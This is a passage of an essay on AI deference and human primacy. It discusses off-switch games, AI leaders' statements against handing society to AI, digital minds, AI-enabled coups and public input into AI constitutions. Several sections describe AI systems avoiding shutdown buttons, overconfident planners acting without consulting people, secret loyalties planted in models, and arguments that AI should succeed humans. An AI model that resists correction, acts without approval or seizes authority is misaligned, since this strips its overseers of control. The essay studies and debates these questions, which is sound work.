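The first row is a counterexample to the claim that the more reliable party should decide. The planner is right 70% of the time and the mayor only 60%, yet deferring to her is worth 1.8, while closing the clinic without her is worth 1. Deferring is better because a bad closure loses twice as much as a good one gains, and she would stop most of the bad ones. If a bad closure lost only 10, deferring would be better only if she erred less than 30% of the time, which is the planner's own error rate. So in this example, the more reliable party should decide if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not necessarily otherwise.

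People who want to keep deciding can therefore defend a human veto without claiming to be wiser than the machine. But the last row supports the other side, because once the planner is nearly certain, a veto makes the expected result worse even if the mayor is right 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, who shouldn't be able to switch it off.

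The machine also defers only because the person's answer is informative, not because she has a right to decide. Someone who values self-government in itself could add that value to the result of deferring. If it were worth 1 in the 99% case, deferring would be better until the mayor erred about 12% of the time. The disagreement would then be partly about how large that value should be.

The mayor in the published model is less likely to err when more is at stake. She allows a plan worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 10, she wrongly stops the good closure 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her in the 70% case is then worth 4.4.

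### When the planner is too sure of itself

The game assumes that the machine is as uncertain as it should be. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that the closure is good when it should be only 70% sure, and the mayor is wrong 10% of the time. The planner calculates that acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it closes the clinic without asking. At 70%, acting alone is worth 1 and deferring 5.7. The planner could make this mistake while sincerely trying to help.

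The planner needs some doubt. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if people sometimes choose badly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident machine is ineffective, so the planner shouldn't doubt everything.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies machines that are wrong about what people want. In one of its games, the machine's goals have a 10% chance of containing a sign error, and in half of those cases the person loses 50 points. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she orders. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine's goals give it no reason to obey. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the button, she gains 0.9 on average. But she loses on average again if the machine can find a way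 to avoid the button.

This gives the city a reason to have a way of stopping the planner that doesn't depend on the planner's own calculations. Human control of the power supply might be enough, as long as the planner can't move itself to another building.

A planner can also go wrong by leaving out something people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that learned a person's preferences from her orders. When she sometimes gave bad orders, a robot with an accurate list of what she might care about did better by occasionally disobeying than by always obeying. If the list left out something she cared about, the robot could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant things did much less harm. A planner that had never considered loneliness might therefore treat the residents' request for hour-long visits as a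 mistake.

Milli and colleagues also tested a precaution. The robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether they made sense under its model of what the person might care about. If too many didn't, it kept obeying. The city could put a new planner through a similar trial, but the trial would reveal omissions in the planner's model only if they showed up in the orders.

In the original game, the person also knows everything relevant that the machine knows, which would hardly be true of a mayor who approves budgets she hasn't read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

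| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. Asking less is better here even though she always makes the best choice she can with the information she has. In other examples, giving the person more information led the assistant to defer less, so briefing the mayor better might not make a planner consult her more often.

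If telling her took no time or effort, the assistant could avoid the problem by telling her what kind of code it had. Garber and colleagues show that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. The planner can't pass on everything it has observed about a four-hundred-page budget, but it may be able to for a single choice, such as whether to close the clinic.

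The original game also involves only one person and one decision, and asking has no downside. The planner makes far more decisions than a mayor could judge well. The city could send her only the decisions that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as closing the clinic, and let the planner reschedule the nurses by itself. But the council should write the list of decisions reserved for her, because an overconfident planner would leave out the ones it was wrong about.

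## Whether humans should keep first place in directing the world

Even if the planner were hardly ever wrong, some residents would still want to reserve decisions for the mayor, because they think people should direct the city whether or not they are better at it. On a larger scale, this is *human primacy*, the position that people and their institutions should keep directing world affairs. Parents similarly think they should raise their own children, even if the couple next door would do it better.

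### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, defended human primacy in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*. The title refers to the expectation that human primacy will end, which he thinks is common but which people mostly whisper or leave implied. If it does end, people might live well off the machines' labour, but a few might rule the rest, or nobody might have much power. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), Ball gives his impression as an insider that this is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and adds that not everyone who holds it welcomes it.

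The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, reported his case against this outcome. He argued that people built society and civilisation, and that this history justifies their continued control over world events. He said AI systems may "join that conversation" but must recognise that it is a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

The argument that humans should keep directing the world because they built civilisation has some appeal, but few people now alive built much of it. A woman who has spent thirty years on a garden does have a better claim to decide what grows there than a visiting botanist. But a baby born in a city tomorrow will get a vote at eighteen without having helped build the city. And if the city's founding families claimed its surplus because their great-grandparents drained the marsh it stands on, the other residents would not take them seriously.

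Authorship can also pass from humans to AI systems. If these systems design most of the next century's bridges and medicines, they will have a history of their own. Ball could reply that they learned from human writing, so their work continues ours. But human students also learn from other people, and we still credit them for what they do.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. People have unfinished projects, and someone who has inherited one has a reason to continue it herself. This explains why people want to keep directing the world, but it doesn't show that anyone else has to let them.

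The Salient agreed with Ball's conclusion but thought he had given people no reason to care about it. Ball spoke of wealth, knowledge and freedom, and of "a man expanded" who asks bolder questions, but had no account of virtue. The magazine complained that he treated human activity as valuable because it is human, even when it is unhealthy. People who hear no better argument may decide that they would rather have AI rule, because it might at least be competent.

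This complaint about motivation is fair, but a right doesn't usually depend on using it well. People keep the vote even if they vote out of spite, and Ball can let them decide what a good life is. Basing primacy on virtue would also make it easier to lose. If people should be in charge because they can choose well, an AI system that chose better would have a stronger claim, and the dispute would be about competence again.

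The magazine also attacked Ball's remedies. It reports that he would restrict some information about AI to a trusted few, perhaps nationalise the industry, and rely on agreements and incentives because direct regulation might drive development underground. It infers that a few companies would gain a monopoly at public expense. Ball may not accept that inference, but a world directed by a few trusted people would still have "human primacy", even though nearly everyone else would have no say.

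### Who else rejects a handover

In late November 2026, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical not to let it. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

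Amodei rejected the report the same day, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since ancient Greece, and that even if they were right, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He treated automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question from governing, and his views on it are mixed.

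That distinction works well for the car, since a passenger who lets the car drive hasn't let it decide where the roads go. It works less well for the city's planner, because the planner decides much of what "good care" means when it schedules the nurses.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that is a thousand times more capable than they are or that improves itself without constraint. He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left.

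Sam Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman agree that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards. Their joint essay says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

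Much of this is about losing control of a dangerous system. If somebody proved that a system was safe, that worry would go away, but Ball's claim about standing and Amodei's claim about self-determination would remain.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would avoid the rivalry between people and AI by building more limited systems. In a November 2025 essay he called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people, tend to specialise in a field such as medical diagnosis, and operate within limits rather than with a high degree of autonomy. Superhuman skill at diagnosis is no obvious reason to put a system in charge of a city. But a competitor may still build a general system.

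Religious leaders argue on different grounds. In May 2025, two days after his election and before his 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the first industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, says that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, because God created people in his image. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, also appealed to Genesis when he told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

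No benchmark result can disprove the claim that God gave humans dominion over the Earth, which gives it an advantage over the argument from authorship. But it gives people who don't believe in God no reason to agree. Believers also dispute what dominion allows, since many read it as a duty to look after the Earth, which people can fail to fulfill.

### What the speakers have to gain

Altman, Wang, Suleyman and Amodei lead companies or divisions that build the systems they warn about, and Ball works for one of them. They have commercial reasons to say that people will stay in charge. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a political backlash. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while defending his own company.

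Some of the statements also seem inconsistent with earlier ones. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Altman writing in 2017 that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. He may have changed his mind, or may always have preferred the merger. Wang said the whole industry probably has to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta is on it.

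The speakers' interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to look at what the speakers have given up for the principle. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Wang says that Meta delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg has asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for self-improvement. Meta would give up less than most laboratories by doing this, because it already has billions of users to serve.

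### Preferring our own kind

Ball chose an awkward name for his position, since "chauvinism" usually means an unreasonable belief that one's own group is superior. White supremacists also think their group should direct everyone else.

Philosophers call discrimination by species *speciesism*, a term Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola gives the examples of people valuing dogs more than pigs, horses more than cows, and humans by far the most. In 2019 he and two colleagues found that people with more speciesist attitudes also tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic. So the attitudes are psychologically related, but that doesn't prove they are equally mistaken.

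Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality to humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so people are neither important nor unimportant to it. In his view, we can only ask what matters from our own point of view, which is a human one.

Williams also thought that "it's a human being" is a different kind of reason from "he's white". People who discriminate by race or sex usually feel they need a further claim, such as that women are less rational, and those claims are false. Somebody who pulls a stranger out of a river because the stranger is a human being doesn't need one.

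Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and very well-informed aliens come to Earth, study our history and conclude that things here will never improve until they remove us. Some people might feel obliged to agree, in order to be impartial. Williams thought the right question to ask them was "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, to make any doubt look like treason. He has a point, because a gang could use the same question just as well to demand loyalty. But the aliens plan to get rid of everybody, and people may defend their lives without being prejudiced. A less violent example is a better test. The question would be much less convincing if the aliens only wanted to take over the budget.

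Partiality also has limits among people. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter rather than on a cleverer stranger, but he may not alter the stranger's exam marks. Similarly, Williams's argument may entitle people to look after human beings first, but they would need a further argument to show that they may also direct every other being with a stake in the result.

### Sharing first place, or giving it up

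Forum on Decentering the Human's *Book Launch* introduces one of the works that challenge putting humans first, Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025). Sebo asks which non-humans matter and what people owe them, and he includes AI systems among the beings that people plan to use on an even larger scale.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that some future AI systems could have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Companies could copy such minds cheaply and run a great many of them on a small amount of electricity. A digital mind might also get far more happiness than a person from the same resources. Bostrom and Shulman think that ignoring these minds could be a moral catastrophe. But they do not argue for handing control to them, and warn that respecting their claims naively could be disastrous for humanity.

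Having interests doesn't always give someone a claim to influence. A five-year-old's interests count, but she can't vote, and her parents are supposed to speak for her. James Mill used this reasoning in 1820 to argue against votes for women, saying that their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands. Few people accept that argument now. People who represent somebody else tend to do it badly when their own interests conflict with that person's, and the owner of an AI system that works all night without pay clearly has such a conflict.

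Others think people should eventually step aside. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's "mind children" and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should "embrace and prepare for" succession by AI rather than resist it.

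Sutton has since given four reasons for expecting succession: no one governs the whole world and could therefore stop it, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Each step is disputable, but even if all four are right, it follows only that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it.

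The moral case for letting machines take first place depends on comparing them to children, and the comparison only partly supports it. Parents are glad when their children outdo them, partly because they brought them up and share a good deal with them. They don't usually leave their house to a stranger for being cleverer. So the case depends largely on whether the machines would care about anything that people care about, which Moravec assumes when he calls them "children".

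The philosopher Huw Price raises a problem for people who want AI to be both moral and obedient. He suggests that human exceptionalism may have to end if machines are to reason morally. A machine that took impartial arguments seriously might ask why human interests always come first, and its designers couldn't stop it from asking without making it worse at moral reasoning. Williams would probably answer that good moral reasoning doesn't have to be impartial between humans and everyone else. In that case, the designers should admit that they are teaching the machine to favor humans.

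### Two test cases

These arguments fare very differently depending on whether AI systems can feel anything and how many of them there are.

| Argument | AI systems that feel nothing | Conscious AI systems, a thousand for each person |
|---|---|---|
| People built civilisation | Survives in its weaker form | Weakens as AI systems build more |
| God gave people their standing | Survives for believers | Survives for believers |
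| People may favour their own kind | Survives | Supports self-protection more than rule |
| AI interests deserve influence | Fails | Survives, but not as one vote per copy |
| AI successors should inherit | Mostly fails | Depends on what they care about |
| Moral machines may reject human exceptionalism | Survives, on behalf of animals | Survives |

In the first case, the planner forecasts and talks as well as ever but experiences nothing. Most philosophers would say it then has no interests, though some think having goals of its own might be enough. If it has no interests, residents don't wrong it by overruling it. Bostrom and Shulman's argument then no longer applies, and the comparison with racism fails because there is no victim.

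Succession looks much worse if nobody is there to benefit from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described such a world, full of technological marvels, as "a Disneyland without children". Sutton could say that knowledge and ability are valuable even if nobody enjoys them, but few parents would give up their grandchildren's future for that.

Price's problem remains, because a machine might follow a moral argument without feeling anything. If it concluded that the residents treat hens appallingly, they would have a reason to treat hens better, but no reason to let the machine run the city. Anyone who wanted it to rule would have to argue from its competence.

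Human primacy is much harder to justify in the second case. A city of 100,000 residents would contain 100 million conscious AI systems. If each system had one vote, the residents would cast about 0.1% of the votes. If no system could vote, about one being in a thousand would permanently govern the rest. White people ruled South Africa in 1960 as about a fifth of its population, and many of them also said that they had built the country.

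Williams's defence is weaker here too. He thought the only question about animals was how people should treat them, since animals can't join the argument, but a conscious planner could join it and ask for a vote.

Still, giving every system a vote would be foolish. The supplier could make another 100 million copies before polling day, all with the same opinion. Electoral law has never had to deal with this, because nobody can create adult human voters overnight. Giving AI systems a fixed share of the vote as a group would remove the reason to make copies. The city could, for example, require a human council and an AI council to agree on decisions. The United States does something similar on a smaller scale by giving Wyoming as many senators as California, which has about 67 times as many people. But if the two councils had equal powers, people would have a veto rather than first place. When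 the councils disagreed, the existing arrangement would continue, which would favor whichever side already preferred it.

Designers might try to avoid the conflict by making AI systems that don't want a vote. Unlike Elster's fox, which wanted the grapes before deciding they were sour, these systems would never have wanted a vote, so nobody would have talked them out of wanting one. But the people who benefited from their contentment would also have designed it, which is a good reason not to treat it as consent.

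People could share wealth with digital minds more easily than they could share power. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways to divide resources: giving everything to people, giving everything to digital minds that benefit enormously from resources, and giving 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to people. They think the third could come close to satisfying both sides if digital minds made the economy vastly richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what people have today. People would then be rich but would direct very little, so this division would help only those who wanted humans to keep first place for the material benefits.

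The residents would keep a strong claim to protect their lives and homes and to run their own affairs. A small country with a large neighbor has the same claim, but that doesn't entitle it to direct its neighbor.

For now, people can decide whether to create conscious AI. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, though there is no agreed test for consciousness. Suleyman has argued that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person", and should avoid even the appearance of consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman also want people to plan in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. Human primacy is easiest to defend for this decision because the AI systems it concerns don't exist yet. Parents similarly decide whether to have a child, but they can't keep deciding everything for her once she has grown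 up.

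## Whose goals count, and how to gather them

People who agree that humans should direct the world can still disagree about which humans. In the city with the surplus, the planner could follow the mayor, the residents, the supplier's engineers or the national government. It could also consider people in the next town, who drink from the same river but can't vote in the city.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever this does to other people. A *socially aligned* system pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network longer, and it also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about.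 If he finds out and keeps running the system anyway, it is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed.

Economists call effects like the polarisation *externalities*, meaning effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated. A socially aligned system may still have some. Korinek and Balwit think a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having if it creates enough value, as long as someone has taken the job losses into account.

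### Users, developers, states and populations

An AI system that follows its user leaves her in charge of her own life, and nobody has to work out what a whole population wants. But the same system would give a paint factory owner excellent help with draining waste into a river.

Developers can add limits that protect third parties, but voters didn't choose those limits, and good intentions aren't enough. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who runs an AI system entirely for society's benefit. Wherever he is wrong about what society wants, he becomes a dictator, and without a democratic process nobody can correct him.

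States have courts, taxes and regulators for dealing with externalities. But voters can replace only some governments, and even a good government tends to neglect foreigners.

Whole populations have the best claim in principle, because they include the people who have to live with the results. But Korinek and Balwit point out that larger groups usually agree on less. Deciding who belongs to the population is also hard. The city can't settle by a vote whether the next town should have a say about the river, because it would first have to decide whether the town may take part in that vote.

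### When the goals are those of a few

A small group could also use AI to seize power and pursue its own goals. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe three ways this could happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). In each, the plotters no longer depend on people who might refuse to take part, as the Alpha Group did in Moscow:

1. A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
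2. An executive or engineer gives AI systems a secret loyalty. They seem to serve everyone, and because they help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. A small group keeps the most capable systems to itself, and uses them for hacking, weapons design and strategy that nobody else can match.

In all three cases the AI may do exactly what its operator wants, so better direct alignment would make the coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best ones. Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so their analysis is based on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups.

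The plotter would also be taking a risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to control them while they did it. If the systems had goals of their own, they could then very easily keep that power for themselves.

Anthropic has put a version of the first remedy into *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses to train Claude. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

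The refusal restricts Claude's own actions but doesn't require it to stop anyone else's coup. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and colleagues write that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A plotter in a government or a laboratory would probably choose a specialised model or retrain an ordinary one. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes making AI systems a fourth actor alongside people, states and companies in a system of checks and balances. A model that refused to join a coup would be such a check, but only while the plotters didn't control its training.

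### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and train a model to prefer answers that follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than training on the choices of paid raters, because the public can read the principles and argue about them. The public could also write the principles.

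Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements.

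The researchers didn't simply count votes. They sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other:

score = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that both groups liked equally needed about 85% support in each. The larger group had nearly twice as many members as the smaller one. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one had liked a statement, about 83% of all participants would have agreed with it, but it would have scored only 0.57.

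*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The method partly answers this objection, because a third of the participants could block what the other two thirds wanted. But it protects only minorities whose votes form a separate group. Deaf people or members of a small religion would probably be spread across both groups and get no special protection.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

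The researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. In the paper's own tests, models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. Over half of the public's principles were about what to do.

Huang and colleagues also made many choices on the public's behalf. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model couldn't do that, though a model with access to e-mail now can. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and the city's residents argue mostly about conflicts between good things.

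The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

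OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some of these, put off others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final proposals. They also had less control over the agenda than the Polis users, because OpenAI had chosen the prompts. OpenAI said in a later post that participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but that nobody else saw or rated them. Participants who raised a neglected concern therefore couldn't find out whether others had raised it too.

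### A machine that writes what a group thinks

People may agree with the same words for different reasons, so a list of popular statements isn't a common position. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system to draft common positions. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate laws come from people giving one another reasons.

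About five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading drafts. The participants then choose one and criticise it, and the system writes a new version.

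In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. An online assembly that resembled the British population produced similar results.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so professional mediators might have done better than the machine. The researchers acknowledged that their system couldn't check facts or keep people on topic. A system that looks for words everyone will accept may also choose vague ones. All three groups in the city could endorse "good care for the old, within reason", and the planner would still have to choose between fifteen minutes and an hour. Habermas might have objected that participants were meant to give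 their reasons to one another, not to a machine.

Using AI in public deliberation may also discourage people from taking part. In a 2025 experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described to 1,850 Germans a deliberation run either by people or with the help of AI. Those who read about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected worse discussions. However, they had only read a description, whereas the British participants had used the system.

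### People in a room

In a citizens' assembly, the organisers choose people by lot, have them question experts for several days or weekends, and ask them for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, with 60 people over three weekends. In Britain, eleven people followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and asked for a system of AI governance that includes citizens.

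Neither eleven people nor sixty can represent a country's opinions very precisely. An assembly is meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to study a question, which a survey can't do. But the organisers choose the experts and the question, so they keep a good deal of control over the agenda.

Assemblies matter most when somebody has to respond to them. In 2017, 64% of a 99-member Irish citizens' assembly wanted abortion to be legal in early pregnancy for any reason. The government called a referendum, and the following year 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. The assemblies on AI have been closer to the French case,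 because no government or company had to put their recommendations to a vote.

### Who writes the constitutions now

Nobody voted on the current version of Claude's constitution. Askell and Carlsmith were its lead authors, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy.

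Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People who attended meetings in March told Scientific American that the aim was to help refine the constitution. According to Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us*, some participants received bound copies, which several thought looked designed to resemble scripture.

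In one conversation, scholars described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic experimented with giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference.

So outsiders have some influence, but Anthropic chooses whom to ask and says only that the conversations "might inform" the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic expects to change the document but doesn't say who has to approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, and would settle for a promise that the company will consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model, and announce publicly if it overrules either. That would make changes more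 visible, but it wouldn't give Claude's users a say.

OpenAI also calls its Model Spec an evolving document. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes exercises like the company's 2025 survey as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But the survey's thousand participants are a very small part of humanity, and they have very little control because OpenAI may decline their suggestions.

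A company could defend this by saying that it makes a product, and that car makers don't ask the public to vote on brake design. That defense is reasonable for much of what the documents cover, but less convincing for how a model used by millions should discuss politics or whom it should obey in a crisis.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Some people think mathematics has already shown that a population can't have goals. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

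- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individuals' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition in the city, because each of housing, research and care loses a majority vote to one of the others. The theorem applies to any rule, no matter who works out the result, so a cleverer planner can't avoid it.

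But it leaves several possibilities open. One is that people's preferences have some structure. For example, if the only question is how much to spend on care, and each person prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking with the middle voter's favourite first.

A rule can also use more than rankings. Suppose the planner could measure how well off each plan would leave each group.

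| | Families | University | Pensioners | Total | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 80 | 40 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| Research | 60 | 90 | 20 | **170** | 20 |
| Care | 50 | 50 | 55 | 155 | **50** |

The groups rank the plans just as they did before, but the circle no longer prevents a decision. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would choose research, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who looks first at the worst off, would choose care. Somebody still has to decide which rule to use and how to compare a pensioner's 55 with a professor's 90.

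Korinek and Balwit prefer to do without a complete ranking. All three groups may agree that any of the plans is better than leaving the money in the bank, even if they can't agree on which is best. On this view, an AI system is socially aligned if it never goes against what society generally agrees on. The planner should then spend the money, but it would have no instruction about what to spend it on. Human rights similarly protect a few things that nearly everyone accepts and leave the rest open.

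Requiring near-universal agreement also prevents circles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each voter can agree with at most two of the three results, so the results can't all have the support of more than two thirds of voters. In a circle of ten options, the limit is nine tenths. But the higher the threshold, the fewer questions society can answer. The public's constitution avoided Arrow's problem in much the same way, by selecting principles without ranking them.

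### What people would want if they knew more

Some proposals try to get more agreement by asking what people would want if they knew more. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) called his version *coherent extrapolated volition*. In his example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B, and a helpful machine would give him box B.

Yudkowsky applied this to everyone. A machine would predict what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more like the person she wished to be, and had matured further alongside other people. It would act only where these wishes agreed and it could predict them well. This would keep the programmers from imposing their own values and allow for moral progress. Yudkowsky later wrote that this was a goal for a mature technology and nobody should attempt it with the first advanced AI.

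One objection is that there may be no single answer to what someone would want. A resident who read economics before novels might end up with different values than if she had read the novels first, and neither set of values is obviously the real one. Improved people might also agree on no more than ordinary people do, which would leave the machine little to act on.

The programmers would also still have a great deal of power, because they would decide whose wishes to include and what "knew more" means, and hardly anyone could check the result. If the machine predicted that wiser residents would want the night clinic closed, a resident could reply, like Estlund, that her wiser self has no authority over her.

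### Taking time to decide

People could do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He and William MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". Stopping every country and company from taking irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries, would require something like a world government, and the people running it might never agree that the reflection was over. Competition is a more immediate problem, because if one country paused to reflect while its rival built more capable AI, the rival might decide the matter first.

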